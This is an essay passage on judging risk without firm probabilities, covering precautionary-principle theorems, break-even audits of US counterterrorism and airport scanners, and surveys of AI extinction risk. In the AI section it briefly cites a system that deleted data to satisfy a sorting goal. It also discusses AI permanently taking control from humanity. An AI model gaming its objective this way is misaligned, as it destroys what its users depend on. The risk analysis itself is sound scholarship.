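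The stronger criticism of the governments is that they did not properly examine what the war might cause, since a bad result does not prove that the decision was bad when they made it. Stern and Wiener judge that the analysis done beforehand was seriously incomplete. They recommend assessing the "full portfolio of risks", both those a measure would increase and those it would reduce, and they want a White House office to review counterterrorism measures as one already reviews environmental rules. Such a review would be harder for terrorism than for pollution, partly because terrorists change their plans to get around each new measure.

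Likelihood alone is not enough either, because the size of each harm also matters. Rendall imagines a US senator before the war who gives a 40% chance to the theory that Saddam has the weapons and will probably use them. Two other theories, that he can be deterred and that he has no weapons, get 30% each. Rendall says the senator should vote against war, because there is a 60% chance that peace is the better policy. That vote maximises the chance of being right. But if an attack were certain under the first theory, and war would surely prevent it, war would be worthwhile as long as it did less than 40% as much harm as the attack. Rendall makes the general point himself with a doctor who refuses to prescribe an acne drug that has a 90% chance of curing the patient and a 10% chance of killing them.

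Stern and Wiener also observe that the political right tends to favour precaution in national security and oppose it in environmental policy, while the left does the reverse. If either side were following a general principle about worst cases, it would take the same position on both.

### Counting only realistic threats

The most common repair is to ignore far-fetched catastrophes, as Gardiner does by limiting his principle to realistic threats. The bioethicist David Resnik similarly recommends reasonable measures against threats that are serious and plausible. His criteria for plausibility include whether a hypothesis is coherent, whether it explains the evidence and whether anything similar has happened before.

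This would remove the more fanciful gods, but it is hard to apply without judging likelihood. Resnik denies that plausibility and likelihood are the same, since a threat may be plausible even if people think it all but impossible. But if he is right, the filter is too weak to solve Manson's problem. Manson's story about emissions cuts seems to pass Resnik's test because it has a good precedent in the 1930s, when a depression helped bring a militarist government to power in Germany and a world war followed. To dismiss the story, we would have to say that it is much less likely than a climate catastrophe.

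Rendall suggests looking for a well-understood mechanism. Scientists know how greenhouse gases warm the planet and have good evidence that higher concentrations are more dangerous than lower ones, whereas preventive wars are often more dangerous than waiting. This is a good way to separate serious threats from idle ones, but it works because a known mechanism is evidence that something could really happen, which gives people a rough idea of how likely it is.

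A strict filter has the opposite problem. Turner and Hartzell note that the more evidence people demand before they count something as a threat, the less useful the precautionary principle is in cases of scientific uncertainty, which it was designed for.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another repair is to set a cutoff and treat any probability below it as zero. Hájek and Jackson illustrate its appeal with "Pascal's mugging", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed from an earlier version by Eliezer Yudkowsky. A mugger promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. Pascal thinks there is a 1-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger is telling the truth, so the offer is worth 100 happy days on average and he hands over the wallet. With a cutoff of one in a trillion, he would treat that chance as zero and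 could keep the wallet.

A cutoff is a judgement about likelihood, and it can miss a large risk made up of many small ones. Suppose regulators ignore any danger with a yearly probability below 1 in a million. A reactor with 10,000 separate ways to melt down, each with a yearly probability of 1 in 10 million, would have a total chance of about 1 in 1,000 per year. Regulators who examined each way separately would ignore all of them.

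Ignoring small probabilities also faces more theoretical objections. Hájek and Jackson report Petra Kosonen's argument that people who do so can be led through a series of bets that is certain to lose them money. Hayden Wilkinson argues that it is better to accept that a tiny chance of a vast good can outweigh a smaller good that is certain, strange as that seems. Hájek and Jackson consider the question open.

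Defenders of precaution cannot easily do without some such exemption. Stefánsson (2019) explains in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* that without one, any increase in the risk of catastrophe, however small, could outweigh any benefit. But he proves that exempting negligible risks violates one condition he thinks a good rule should satisfy, and that exempting negligible increases in risk violates another.

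With either repair, a government can still judge that a pandemic is likely enough to pass a threshold and an alien invasion is not, without having a figure for either. It can then take credible threats seriously before it has proof, and judge the risks of its own remedies by the same standard. This would have helped with asbestos. But a threshold does not distinguish a 1-in-2 danger from a 1-in-1,000 danger once both have passed it, so the government still could not tell which to guard against first or when to stop.

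### Peterson's two theorems

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that any precise version of the precautionary principle conflicts with other rules of rational choice. He assumed only that people can say which outcomes are more likely and which are better, not that they have numerical probabilities. He called an outcome "fatal" if it is bad enough for the principle to apply.

Peterson's first theorem concerns the principle that people should prefer the option less likely to have a fatal outcome, and be indifferent between options equally likely to have one. Peterson also assumes that, other things being equal, it is better for a worse outcome to be less likely. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, gives a simplified proof that this reasonable rule conflicts with the principle. Suppose two laboratory designs each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fatal accident.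 With design A, nine in ten fatal accidents would kill 1,000 people and the tenth would kill a million. With design B, nine in ten would kill a million and the tenth would kill 1,000. The principle requires indifference between the designs because fatal accidents are equally likely, but the second rule makes design A better.

A defender can avoid this problem by dropping the part about indifference, and Stewart admits that some would want to. Peterson's second theorem therefore uses a weaker principle, which Boyer-Kassem quotes in full in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017). Under this principle, people should prefer the option that is less likely to have a fatal outcome, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad, that neither is negligibly unlikely, and that the difference in likelihood is large enough. The principle no longer relies on severity alone, because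 it compares likelihoods and includes a cutoff, but it leaves out the benefits.

Peterson showed that this principle is inconsistent with three other conditions taken together:

- **Dominance.** If one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, people do not prefer the other.
- **Total order.** People can rank all their options consistently.
- **The Archimedean condition.** If people become less likely to get an excellent outcome and more likely to get a merely good one, some non-negligible fall in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.

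The Archimedean condition causes most of the trouble, since it allows people to trade safety against benefits.

### Boyer-Kassem's objections

Boyer-Kassem accepts the logic of the proof but disputes its assumptions. One objection is that Peterson's chooser must be able to list the possible outcomes, while many people think precaution matters most when nobody can list them. For example, before scientists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone, a list of the chemicals' possible harms would probably have left out ozone loss.

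Boyer-Kassem also objects to the Archimedean condition. Peterson himself describes the idea behind the precautionary principle as the belief that some outcomes are so bad that no benefit could compensate for them. Someone who believes this will reject the condition from the start. More generally, Boyer-Kassem doubts that people can always compare different kinds of value, such as an economic gain in one place and lost lives in another.

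His remaining objection is that Peterson's principle is based only on the most likely route to a fatal outcome. In his example, a team has to repair a leaking nuclear plant. Suppose, for illustration, that one method has a 10% chance of killing the team through a single fault, while the other could kill them through any of ten faults, each with a probability of about 2%. Under Peterson's principle, the team would compare 10% with 2% and choose the second method, although its total risk is about 20%.

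Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, replied that Boyer-Kassem had not questioned the theorem's validity, but conceded that the intuition behind the Archimedean condition conflicts with the precautionary principle. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, took this concession as support for his reading that the theorem only shows where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis. People who reject trade-offs between catastrophes and benefits may be wrong, but they are not contradicting themselves.

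According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, Peterson falls back on the view that the principle can still guide what decision-makers believe, for example by making them readier to accept a false alarm than to miss a real danger. This does not avoid Manson's problem, because they would then have to be equally ready to believe that the remedy is dangerous.

### Stewart's stronger version

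Some of Boyer-Kassem's objections depend on how much Peterson assumed. Stewart proves similar results from much less:

| | Peterson's second theorem | Stewart's version |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | People can say which of two outcomes is likelier | Some pairs may be impossible to compare |
| Value | People can rank all their options | People need only say which options are acceptable |
| Trade-offs | Some fall in the chance of catastrophe always exactly offsets a loss of benefits | In at least one case, an option with a substantially higher chance of catastrophe is acceptable |
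| Dominance | Assumed | Not needed |

Stewart addresses the problem of comparing values by judging whether options are acceptable instead of ranking them. Someone may be unable to say how saving an 80-year-old compares with saving a 10-year-old, and still regard both choices as acceptable. Stewart's principle also avoids the problem with the nuclear plant, because it applies only when each option has exactly one catastrophic outcome, and it counts all the ways of reaching that outcome together.

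On unknown outcomes, Stewart replies that the principle has no interesting use unless people can specify the relevant outcomes at least roughly. This seems right, because people who have never thought of ozone depletion can't use a rule about catastrophes to identify the chemicals that cause it.

Stewart's second theorem is hard to dispute, but mainly because its two assumptions almost directly contradict each other. One is the principle itself, which never allows a substantially higher chance of catastrophe in exchange for benefits. The other is that this trade-off is acceptable at least once. Boyer-Kassem can still say that a determined defender of precaution will reject the second assumption. But the defender must then reject every such trade-off, including ones that most people accept. For example, societies keep large dams for their water and electricity, even though a failure could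 kill thousands of people.

Stewart thinks precaution can still work if people consider trade-offs before worst cases. Under bounded uncertainty, where people know only the range a probability falls in, they first keep only the options that have the best expected result for at least one probability in that range. From those, they choose the option whose expected result is least bad under the most unfavourable probability.

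Suppose one of two theories is true, and a government knows only that the first has a probability between 40% and 60%. Waiting leads to a loss of 100 if the first theory is true, and acting leads to a loss of 90 if the second is true. A compromise leads to a loss of 52 either way.

| Option | Expected loss if the first theory is 40% likely | Expected loss if it is 60% likely | Largest expected loss |
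|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Act | 54 | 36 | 54 |
| Compromise | 52 | 52 | 52 |

Someone who looked only at the last column would choose the compromise. Stewart's rule eliminates it because, at every probability in the range, either waiting or acting has a smaller expected loss. The rule then selects acting. A cautious government might object that the compromise was the safest choice available. Stewart acknowledges this kind of complaint, that a large gain in security should be worth some sacrifice elsewhere, but he knows of no precise and coherent rule that allows for it.

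The philosopher Paul Bartha and his co-authors put avoiding catastrophe first and considering expected results second. When every option carries some chance of catastrophe, people can only make catastrophe less likely in the first step, so they have to compare likelihoods from the start.

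## Asking how likely a catastrophe would have to be: counterterrorism spending after 2001

A government that cannot estimate how likely a catastrophe is can still use break-even analysis to work out how likely the catastrophe would have to be for a precaution to pay for itself. People may be quite sure that the true probability is above or below that break-even figure, even if they can't estimate it.

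### The formula and where it stops working

On average, a precaution saves the probability of the catastrophe, multiplied by the loss and by the share of the risk that the precaution removes. It breaks even when this saving equals its cost:

break-even probability = cost ÷ (loss × share of the risk removed)

The city's dam measure, which removed the whole risk, broke even at a 1 in 7,100 chance of failure. If it removed only half the risk, it would break even at 1 in 3,550. Engineers who put the chance of failure between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 5,000 could no longer assure the council that the measure was worth buying, because part of their range would be below the break-even point.

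Sunstein recommends break-even analysis for bounded uncertainty. In one of his examples, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can say which part of that range is more likely, but the rule should clearly go ahead. In another, a new technology has costs of $500 million and benefits between $600 million and $500 billion, so banning it would be a mistake.

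These cases are easy because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose instead that the cybersecurity rule would bring either $50 million or $5 billion in benefits. It would be worth adopting if the chance of the larger benefit was above about 1%. Officials would again need to estimate the likelihood, but only roughly.

Sunstein concedes that the method fails when neither costs nor benefits have useful limits. He imagines a technology whose costs could be anything from zero to $900 billion or much more, including human extinction, and whose benefits are just as uncertain. Suppose a ban would prevent all the harm but give up $900 million of benefits. The break-even probability is 1 in 1,000 if the harm would be $900 billion, and 1 in a million if it would be $900 trillion. But the lost benefits might also be a thousand times larger, which would raise both probabilities a thousandfold,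 so someone who is free to choose both numbers can get almost any answer.

### The one percent doctrine

In 2001, a CIA analyst told Vice President Dick Cheney that al-Qaeda probably had no nuclear weapon, but that he could not be certain. Cheney replied that if there was a 1% chance that al-Qaeda had one, "you have to pursue it as if it were true", a position that became known as the one percent doctrine. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) quotes the reply from the memoir of George Tenet, then director of the CIA.

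The doctrine includes a likelihood but doesn't use it to set the size of the response. A 1% chance of losing $5 trillion is an expected loss of $50 billion, so a certain loss of $5 trillion would justify spending a hundred times as much. A government that followed the doctrine would also give a 1% threat the same priority as an equally severe 90% threat. Cheney may only have meant that the government should investigate. A 1% chance of a nuclear attack easily justifies an investigation, which costs far less than $50 billion.

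Federal spending on homeland security rose from $20.1 billion in 2001 to $75 billion in 2009. Mueller and Stewart estimate that the extra cost of domestic security over the decade exceeded $1 trillion, including indirect costs such as airport delays but not the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

Some of the early spending was probably reasonable given what officials believed. Intelligence agencies estimated that there might be 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives in the country, and Rudy Giuliani, then mayor of New York, later recalled that security experts expected dozens of similar attacks over many years. If they had been right, a very large programme would have been worth its cost. But in 2005 the FBI and other agencies reported that they had found no true al-Qaeda sleeper cells in the United States, and spending continued to grow.

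The Department of Homeland Security, created after the attacks, gave likelihood little weight when it decided what to protect. Mueller and Stewart cite a Congressional Research Service study of the department's scoring system, which gave a possible target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 points for the likelihood of one. The department added the two scores, although calculating expected loss requires multiplying them. A bridge that nobody would ever attack could therefore score 80 and outrank a less important building that terrorists were certain to attack, which might score 60. The scores also did not show whether any target was worth the cost of protecting.

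### Mueller and Stewart's audit

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, a civil engineer, calculated what the extra spending would have to achieve to be worthwhile. They counted only the rise in yearly government spending since 2001, which was $75 billion in 2010 dollars. Of this, $50 billion was for federal homeland security, $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion for state and local governments.

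Mueller and Stewart chose assumptions that favoured the spending. They supposed that the security measures in place before September 2001, together with a more watchful public, removed 50% of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45%. The 45% figure is probably generous, because governments tend to adopt the cheapest and most effective measures first, and because passengers and crew stopped the men who tried to blow up airliners with a shoe bomb in 2001 and an underwear bomb in 2009.

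Their typical attack was like the car bomb that a man tried to set off in New York's Times Square in 2010. They put the loss at $100 million, which they considered high for a small attack. The formula then gives:

$75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45) = 1,667 attacks a year

This is more than four a day. Mueller and Stewart describe it as the number of attacks the new spending would have to stop, which is not quite right. The spending pays for itself if it stops 750 attacks a year, because those would cost $75 billion. For a 45% reduction to amount to 750, 1,667 attacks would have to succeed each year without any security. The correction hardly helps the case for the spending, because 750 a year is still about two a day.

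The answer varies greatly with the size of the attack. The table shows how often each kind of attack would have to succeed, if there were no security, for the $75 billion in spending to break even.

| Attack | Loss | Spending removes 10% of the risk | Spending removes 45% | Spending removes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack | $100 million | 7,500 a year | 1,667 a year | 833 a year |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 1,500 a year | 333 a year | 167 a year |
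| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 150 a year | 33 a year | 17 a year |
| September 2001 | $200 billion | 4 a year | 1 every 14 months | 1 every 2.4 years |
| Nuclear bomb in a port | $1 trillion | 3 every 4 years | 1 every 6 years | 1 every 12 years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal, New York | $5 trillion | 1 every 7 years | 1 every 30 years | 1 every 60 years |

Three years later, in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) raised the estimated loss from a Times Square bombing to $500 million, based on what the Boston attack had cost. They also assumed that the new spending removed 50% of the risk. These changes reduced the break-even figure from 1,667 attacks a year to 300, of which the new spending would have to stop 150. The figure was therefore sensitive to the assumptions, but the conclusion still held because 300 attacks a year is almost one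 a day.

The nuclear case best supports the spending. One attack every 30 years is a yearly chance of 3.3%, which Mueller and Stewart compare with Cheney's 1%. They point out that al-Qaeda would need both a bomb and the ability to set it off in a crowded American city. Even a 1% yearly chance of an explosion at Grand Central would justify spending up to $22.5 billion a year on measures that cut the risk by 45%. But they argue that people who fear this outcome should pay for measures against nuclear terrorism, and it is hard to see how guarding office buildings would help much.

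The table treats each kind of attack separately, although the same spending may protect against all of them. Suppose that without security there would be a Boston-sized attack every year, a London-sized one every two years, another September 2001 every 20 years and a nuclear explosion at Grand Central every 200 years. The expected loss would be $38 billion a year, about two-thirds of it from the nuclear bomb. Preventing half of that loss would save $19 billion a year, roughly a quarter of what the government spent. With the other attack rates unchanged, the spending would break even only if the nuclear attack would otherwise happen about once every 36 years. Anyone who defends the whole increase must therefore rely heavily on the attack whose likelihood is hardest to estimate.

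Mueller and Stewart's audit finds that some measures may be justified. The FBI spent about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism. Assuming that this removed 90% of the risk, they calculate that it would be worthwhile if it prevented one attack like September 2001 every 60 years. They accept that some people will find that plausible. They also think that stronger cockpit doors are worth their cost. Air marshals and body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's programme, but seemed to reduce the risk negligibly.

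### How the government assessed the risk

Congress asked for an outside review of the department's methods. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) judged the department's models of floods, earthquakes and hurricanes to be near the state of the art. It found none of the other methods adequate for decisions, because nobody had tested whether they were valid or reliable. The review committee thought the department's definition of risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence was sound but often badly applied.

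The committee also advised against combining terrorism and natural disasters in a single measure of risk, because the science did not yet support it. This is a problem for any rule that ranks bombs against floods by expected loss. The committee was more hopeful about comparing specific ways of reducing risk, such as investments that would help a city recover from either kind of event.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the part of DHS that screens airline passengers, later used break-even analysis to defend its body scanners. After a court ordered it to consult the public on the scanners, TSA published a proposal in 2013. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, objected that the proposal contained neither an estimate of how much the scanners reduced the probability of an attack nor a break-even analysis. Harper, Mueller and Stewart submitted a comment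 arguing that the scanners were not worth their cost and might not stop attacks.

The final rule, TSA's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016), included the missing analysis. TSA estimated that the scanners cost about $205 million a year, and considered a bomber destroying one of five types of aircraft. It valued each life at $9.1 million and added the cost of the plane and the emergency response. The total loss ranged from $1.1 billion for a Boeing 737-700 to $4.8 billion for an Airbus A380. To justify their cost, the scanners would have to prevent one attack every 5.25 years if the planes were small, or every 23.5 years if they were very large.

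These figures are for attacks prevented, so they don't account for the share of the risk that the scanners remove. If scanners stopped only half of the bombers who would otherwise succeed, there would have to be one such bomber every 2.6 to 11.8 years. The result depends just as much on the scanners' cost. Mueller and Stewart had put it at $1.2 billion a year, at which the scanners would have to save a Boeing 737-800 about every 14 months.

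TSA never says how likely an attack is, so readers have to judge whether the break-even frequency is plausible. It lists four plots against aircraft between 2001 and 2012, two of them with bombs hidden in underwear. Two such plots in eleven years is close to the break-even frequency for the smaller planes. But neither bomb destroyed an aircraft, and the 2009 bomber boarded in Amsterdam, where TSA does not run the checkpoints. This record supports the scanners only weakly, but it is much better than no evidence.

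An earlier study, declassified in 2024, left out even more. TSA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) for the Procurement of Advanced Imaging Technology (AIT)* (2011) defined risk as the damage from an attack multiplied by the chance that an attempt would succeed. It then compared the cost of the scanners with the damage from one to thirteen attempts, without estimating how many attempts there would be. This method can show which screening method works best against a bomber at the checkpoint, but not whether enough bombers will come to make that screening worth buying.

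### Adaptation, deterrence and fear

Defenders of the spending can reply that terrorists, unlike floods, adapt to defenses. The National Research Council warned against assigning a fixed probability to attacks by an intelligent opponent, and recommended models in which the threat changes as each side reacts to the other. So a low rate of past attacks may be a poor guide to what would happen if the government cut spending.

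Protection can also be less valuable when attackers adapt to it. TSA's secret study assumed that a skilled attacker would always choose one of the 150 checkpoint lanes without a scanner, so the scanners elsewhere would achieve little against him unless those lanes had something comparable. Mueller and Stewart argue that a dedicated terrorist who finds one target well guarded can easily pick another. If so, assuming that the spending halves the risk may be far too generous.

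A related reply is that there were few attacks because the spending worked. The journalist James Fallows noted that this is convenient for politicians, who can say that a quiet year shows the measures are working and an attack shows the country needs more of them. Because this reasoning supports more spending whatever happens, it cannot be used to decide when to stop.

The spending may still have prevented attacks, and this can be checked against the audit's own assumptions. If 300 Boston-sized attacks a year would succeed without security, and all the measures together prevent 95% of them, about 15 a year should still succeed. In the twelve years after September 2001, Islamist terrorists carried out one such attack. Security could explain this only if it were more than 99.9% effective. A much simpler explanation is that there were never hundreds of such attacks to stop.

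The known plots support this. Mueller and Stewart count 54 cases of Islamist terrorists who planned or carried out violence in the United States over those twelve years, killing 19 people. Few of the plots could have caused $500 million of damage. Officials sometimes say they have secretly foiled many others, but when Dana Priest, a *Washington Post* reporter, asked for examples, even in general terms, she received none. There were also few plots in the months after September 2001, before most of the new measures were in place, which is hard to explain if those measures were the deterrent.

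This evidence is much better at ruling out hundreds of medium-sized attacks than one enormous attack. In August 2001, the record contained nothing as destructive as what happened the next month. Mueller and Stewart answer that people usually mistake extreme events for the start of a trend. In 1996, after a religious group released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, the historian Walter Laqueur wrote that some terrorists would almost certainly use weapons of mass destruction in the foreseeable future, and fifteen years later none had. This is a fair reason to doubt such predictions, but it does not show that the yearly chance of a nuclear attack is below 3.3%. To show that, people would need to examine how terrorists could obtain a bomb and how hard each step would be.

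Another reply is that terrorism does harm that a count of deaths and damaged buildings leaves out. TSA says its analysis understates the scanners' benefits for this reason, and quotes Sunstein's remark that "fear is a real social cost". People who are afraid to fly spend less on travel, and the whole economy may suffer.

Mueller and Stewart already include much of this. Of the $200 billion in losses they use for September 2001, deaths account for $20 billion and physical damage for $30 billion, and most of the rest is lost economic output. A study for the department suggested counting each death from terrorism as two ordinary deaths. Doubling every loss in the audit would still leave the break-even point at 150 Boston-sized attacks a year, down from 300. The effect of fear also varies a great deal. After a gunman killed 13 people at the Fort Hood army base in 2009, there was little sign of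 widespread anxiety or economic damage.

Security measures have side effects too. According to one estimate that Mueller and Stewart cite, airport delays caused about 500 extra road deaths a year because some people drove instead of flying. By comparison, Islamist terrorists killed 200 to 300 people a year worldwide outside war zones in the years after 2001. If fear is a large part of the harm, the government could also try to reduce it directly by telling people that an American's yearly chance of dying in a terrorist attack was about 1 in 3.5 million.

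## Estimating the likelihood of an AI catastrophe and pricing its reduction

People who argue about counterterrorism spending can compare a break-even probability with decades of plots and attacks, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. Researchers still publish estimates of the probability that AI will kill everyone or permanently take control from humanity, and they disagree about whether governments should use these estimates.

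### The case against using the numbers

In the 2024 Normal Tech essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on such estimates. They considered how a forecaster might convince a sceptic that an estimate is sound, and concluded that every method fails for AI.

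Most forecasters rely on past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Choosing different drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these indicates whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

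A forecaster can also use a theory to estimate how likely an event is. Astronomers have never watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can work out how often large ones should happen. No theory of technology and politics allows a similar calculation for AI.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other questions, tried to persuade each other. The middle half of the AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while the middle half of the superforecasters put it between roughly zero and 1%.

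A good forecasting record cannot settle who is right, because ordinary questions hardly test judgement of rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same except that they never go below 1%. The second would call a one-in-a-million danger a 1% danger. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart under a common scoring rule. Their formula gives about ten thousand forecasts for someone who never goes below 10%. A record could therefore expose gross exaggeration in principle, but only about things like elections and wars.

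They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. The scoring rule also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to guess high.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to giving a unique event a probability. They conclude that governments should adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. But the claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk is also about likelihood, and it has no better reference class than the claims they criticise. They place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom, which is a reasonable principle for a liberal state but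 isn't evidence that restrictions are more dangerous than the technology. A reader commenting on their essay asked whether policies should also have to help if the risk is high.

### Tokson's reply

Within weeks, the law professor Matthew Tokson answered them in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), pointing out that governments already regulate pandemics, climate change and genetic modification without precise probabilities. Tokson recommends maximin when a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, and cites California's proposed SB 1047, which would impose basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, as a small step in the right direction.

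Maximin doesn't support such a bill. Like the laboratory's seals, safety requirements would make a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out, so a strict follower of maximin would refuse to pay for them. They would favour a complete ban almost regardless of its drawbacks, provided the ban had no catastrophic worst case. Tokson wants neither to reject safety requirements nor to impose a complete ban, and accepts that regulation may be unjustified if its costs outweigh the harm it prevents. Using the word "nontrivial" also requires a judgement about likelihood.

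Tokson's other argument is more useful. An AI extinction requires several things to happen, and each has some precedent:

- Someone builds an AI that is more capable than people in general. AI already beats people at chess, Go and many standardised tests.
- The AI's goals conflict with human interests. One system that was supposed to sort data quickly found that the quickest way was to delete the data.
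- The conflict destroys humanity. Since people came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate.

A forecaster can estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and multiply the estimates. Estimates of 60%, 20% and 10% give 1.2%, while 90%, 50% and 50% give 22.5%. The method therefore does little to narrow the range, but two people can use it to find where they disagree and what evidence might change their minds. It is weakest on the last step, because the precedents involve species that had not designed their rivals and could not study them in advance.

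Tokson also says that most AI experts put the risk at 10% or more. That overstates the evidence, as the surveys below show.

### Uncertainty as a reason to relax

It is a mistake to conclude from all this uncertainty that there is little to worry about. The blogger Scott Alexander names this mistake in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, which criticizes an argument by the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had argued that society should go ahead with AI because nobody can predict the effects of such a radical technology, just as nobody could predict those of fire or the printing press.

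Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship 100 miles long approaching the earth. Nobody could say what would happen, and nobody would find this reassuring. He considers three ways to rescue Cowen's argument:

- Perhaps inventions have a reassuring record, since there have been about a hundred major ones and none has killed humanity. But there have also been about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species succeeded another, and the older species died out each time. One record suggests a risk near 0% and the other a risk near 100%.
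- Perhaps extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1% chance. But the aliens might be traders, missionaries or long dead, and a person could make the danger seem as small as they liked by inventing more harmless stories.
- Perhaps people should assume a zero chance until someone proves otherwise. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, some experts said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, and treated this as evidence that it did not.

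These replies are convincing, but Alexander's own method has problems too. He says people who know nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance. By that rule, extinction, permanent dictatorship and a golden age would each have a 50% chance, although at most one can happen. He puts the risk of extinction at 33% after much thought but does not derive the figure, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint.

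They don't commit the fallacy themselves, since they never say that AI is safe. But a government cannot avoid the problem by declining to name a probability. If it rejects a precaution that would pay for itself at a 1% risk, it is acting as if the risk were below 1%. That is reasonable only if it has some grounds for thinking the risk is that low.

### What surveys and forecasts say

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers about extinction, using four versions of the question. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. The majority that Tokson mentions therefore existed for only one version. One version asked for the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers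 to that version had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

A government that decides by expected loss should use the average of the probabilities it finds credible, which would favour the mean of 16.2% over the median. But a few very high answers can raise a mean a great deal, and nobody knows whether those respondents deserve equal weight. Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. In the same paper, people who came to a Harvard event about AI risk were asked a similar question before it began, and their mean answer was 50.5%.

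Debate doesn't seem to make people agree about the risk. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics spent April and May 2023 examining why they disagreed. The concerned group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12%.

Newer forecasts separate the danger from the speed of progress. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these median answers:

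| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The experts also compared AI with other dangers, which is necessary for ranking them. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of all the risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

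Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report much higher probabilities for a lower threshold. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, letting them read each other's reasons and revise their answers. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. They gave the most worrying risk, AI with dangerous capabilities, a 21.5% chance. With practical precautions, five risks remained above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

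If those 24 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be above 70% even with precautions. They overlap heavily, so the experts need not believe the chance is that high. The definition of catastrophe is also very broad, since it includes either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. At $14.2 million per life, a million deaths are about 140 times as bad as a $100 billion loss. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

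Language models give more uniform answers than human researchers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the survey question. Their median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the human researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk, since they probably learned from much of the same human writing.

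Numbers can also change as people repeat them. CBS News (2026) reported that in September 2026 a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that no data supports such figures, but restated this one as more than 10% by 2030. The shorter period would make the yearly risk about two and a half times as high.

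Verbal estimates are no clearer. That same week, the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. One listener might take this to mean 1% and another 30%. With a number, someone can at least compare it with a break-even probability.

### Joining scenarios to probabilities

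Someone has to think of a disaster before anyone can estimate its probability. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that, with AI, thinking of the possible disasters is harder than estimating their probabilities, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. People also tend to assume that the worst past event is the worst that can happen.

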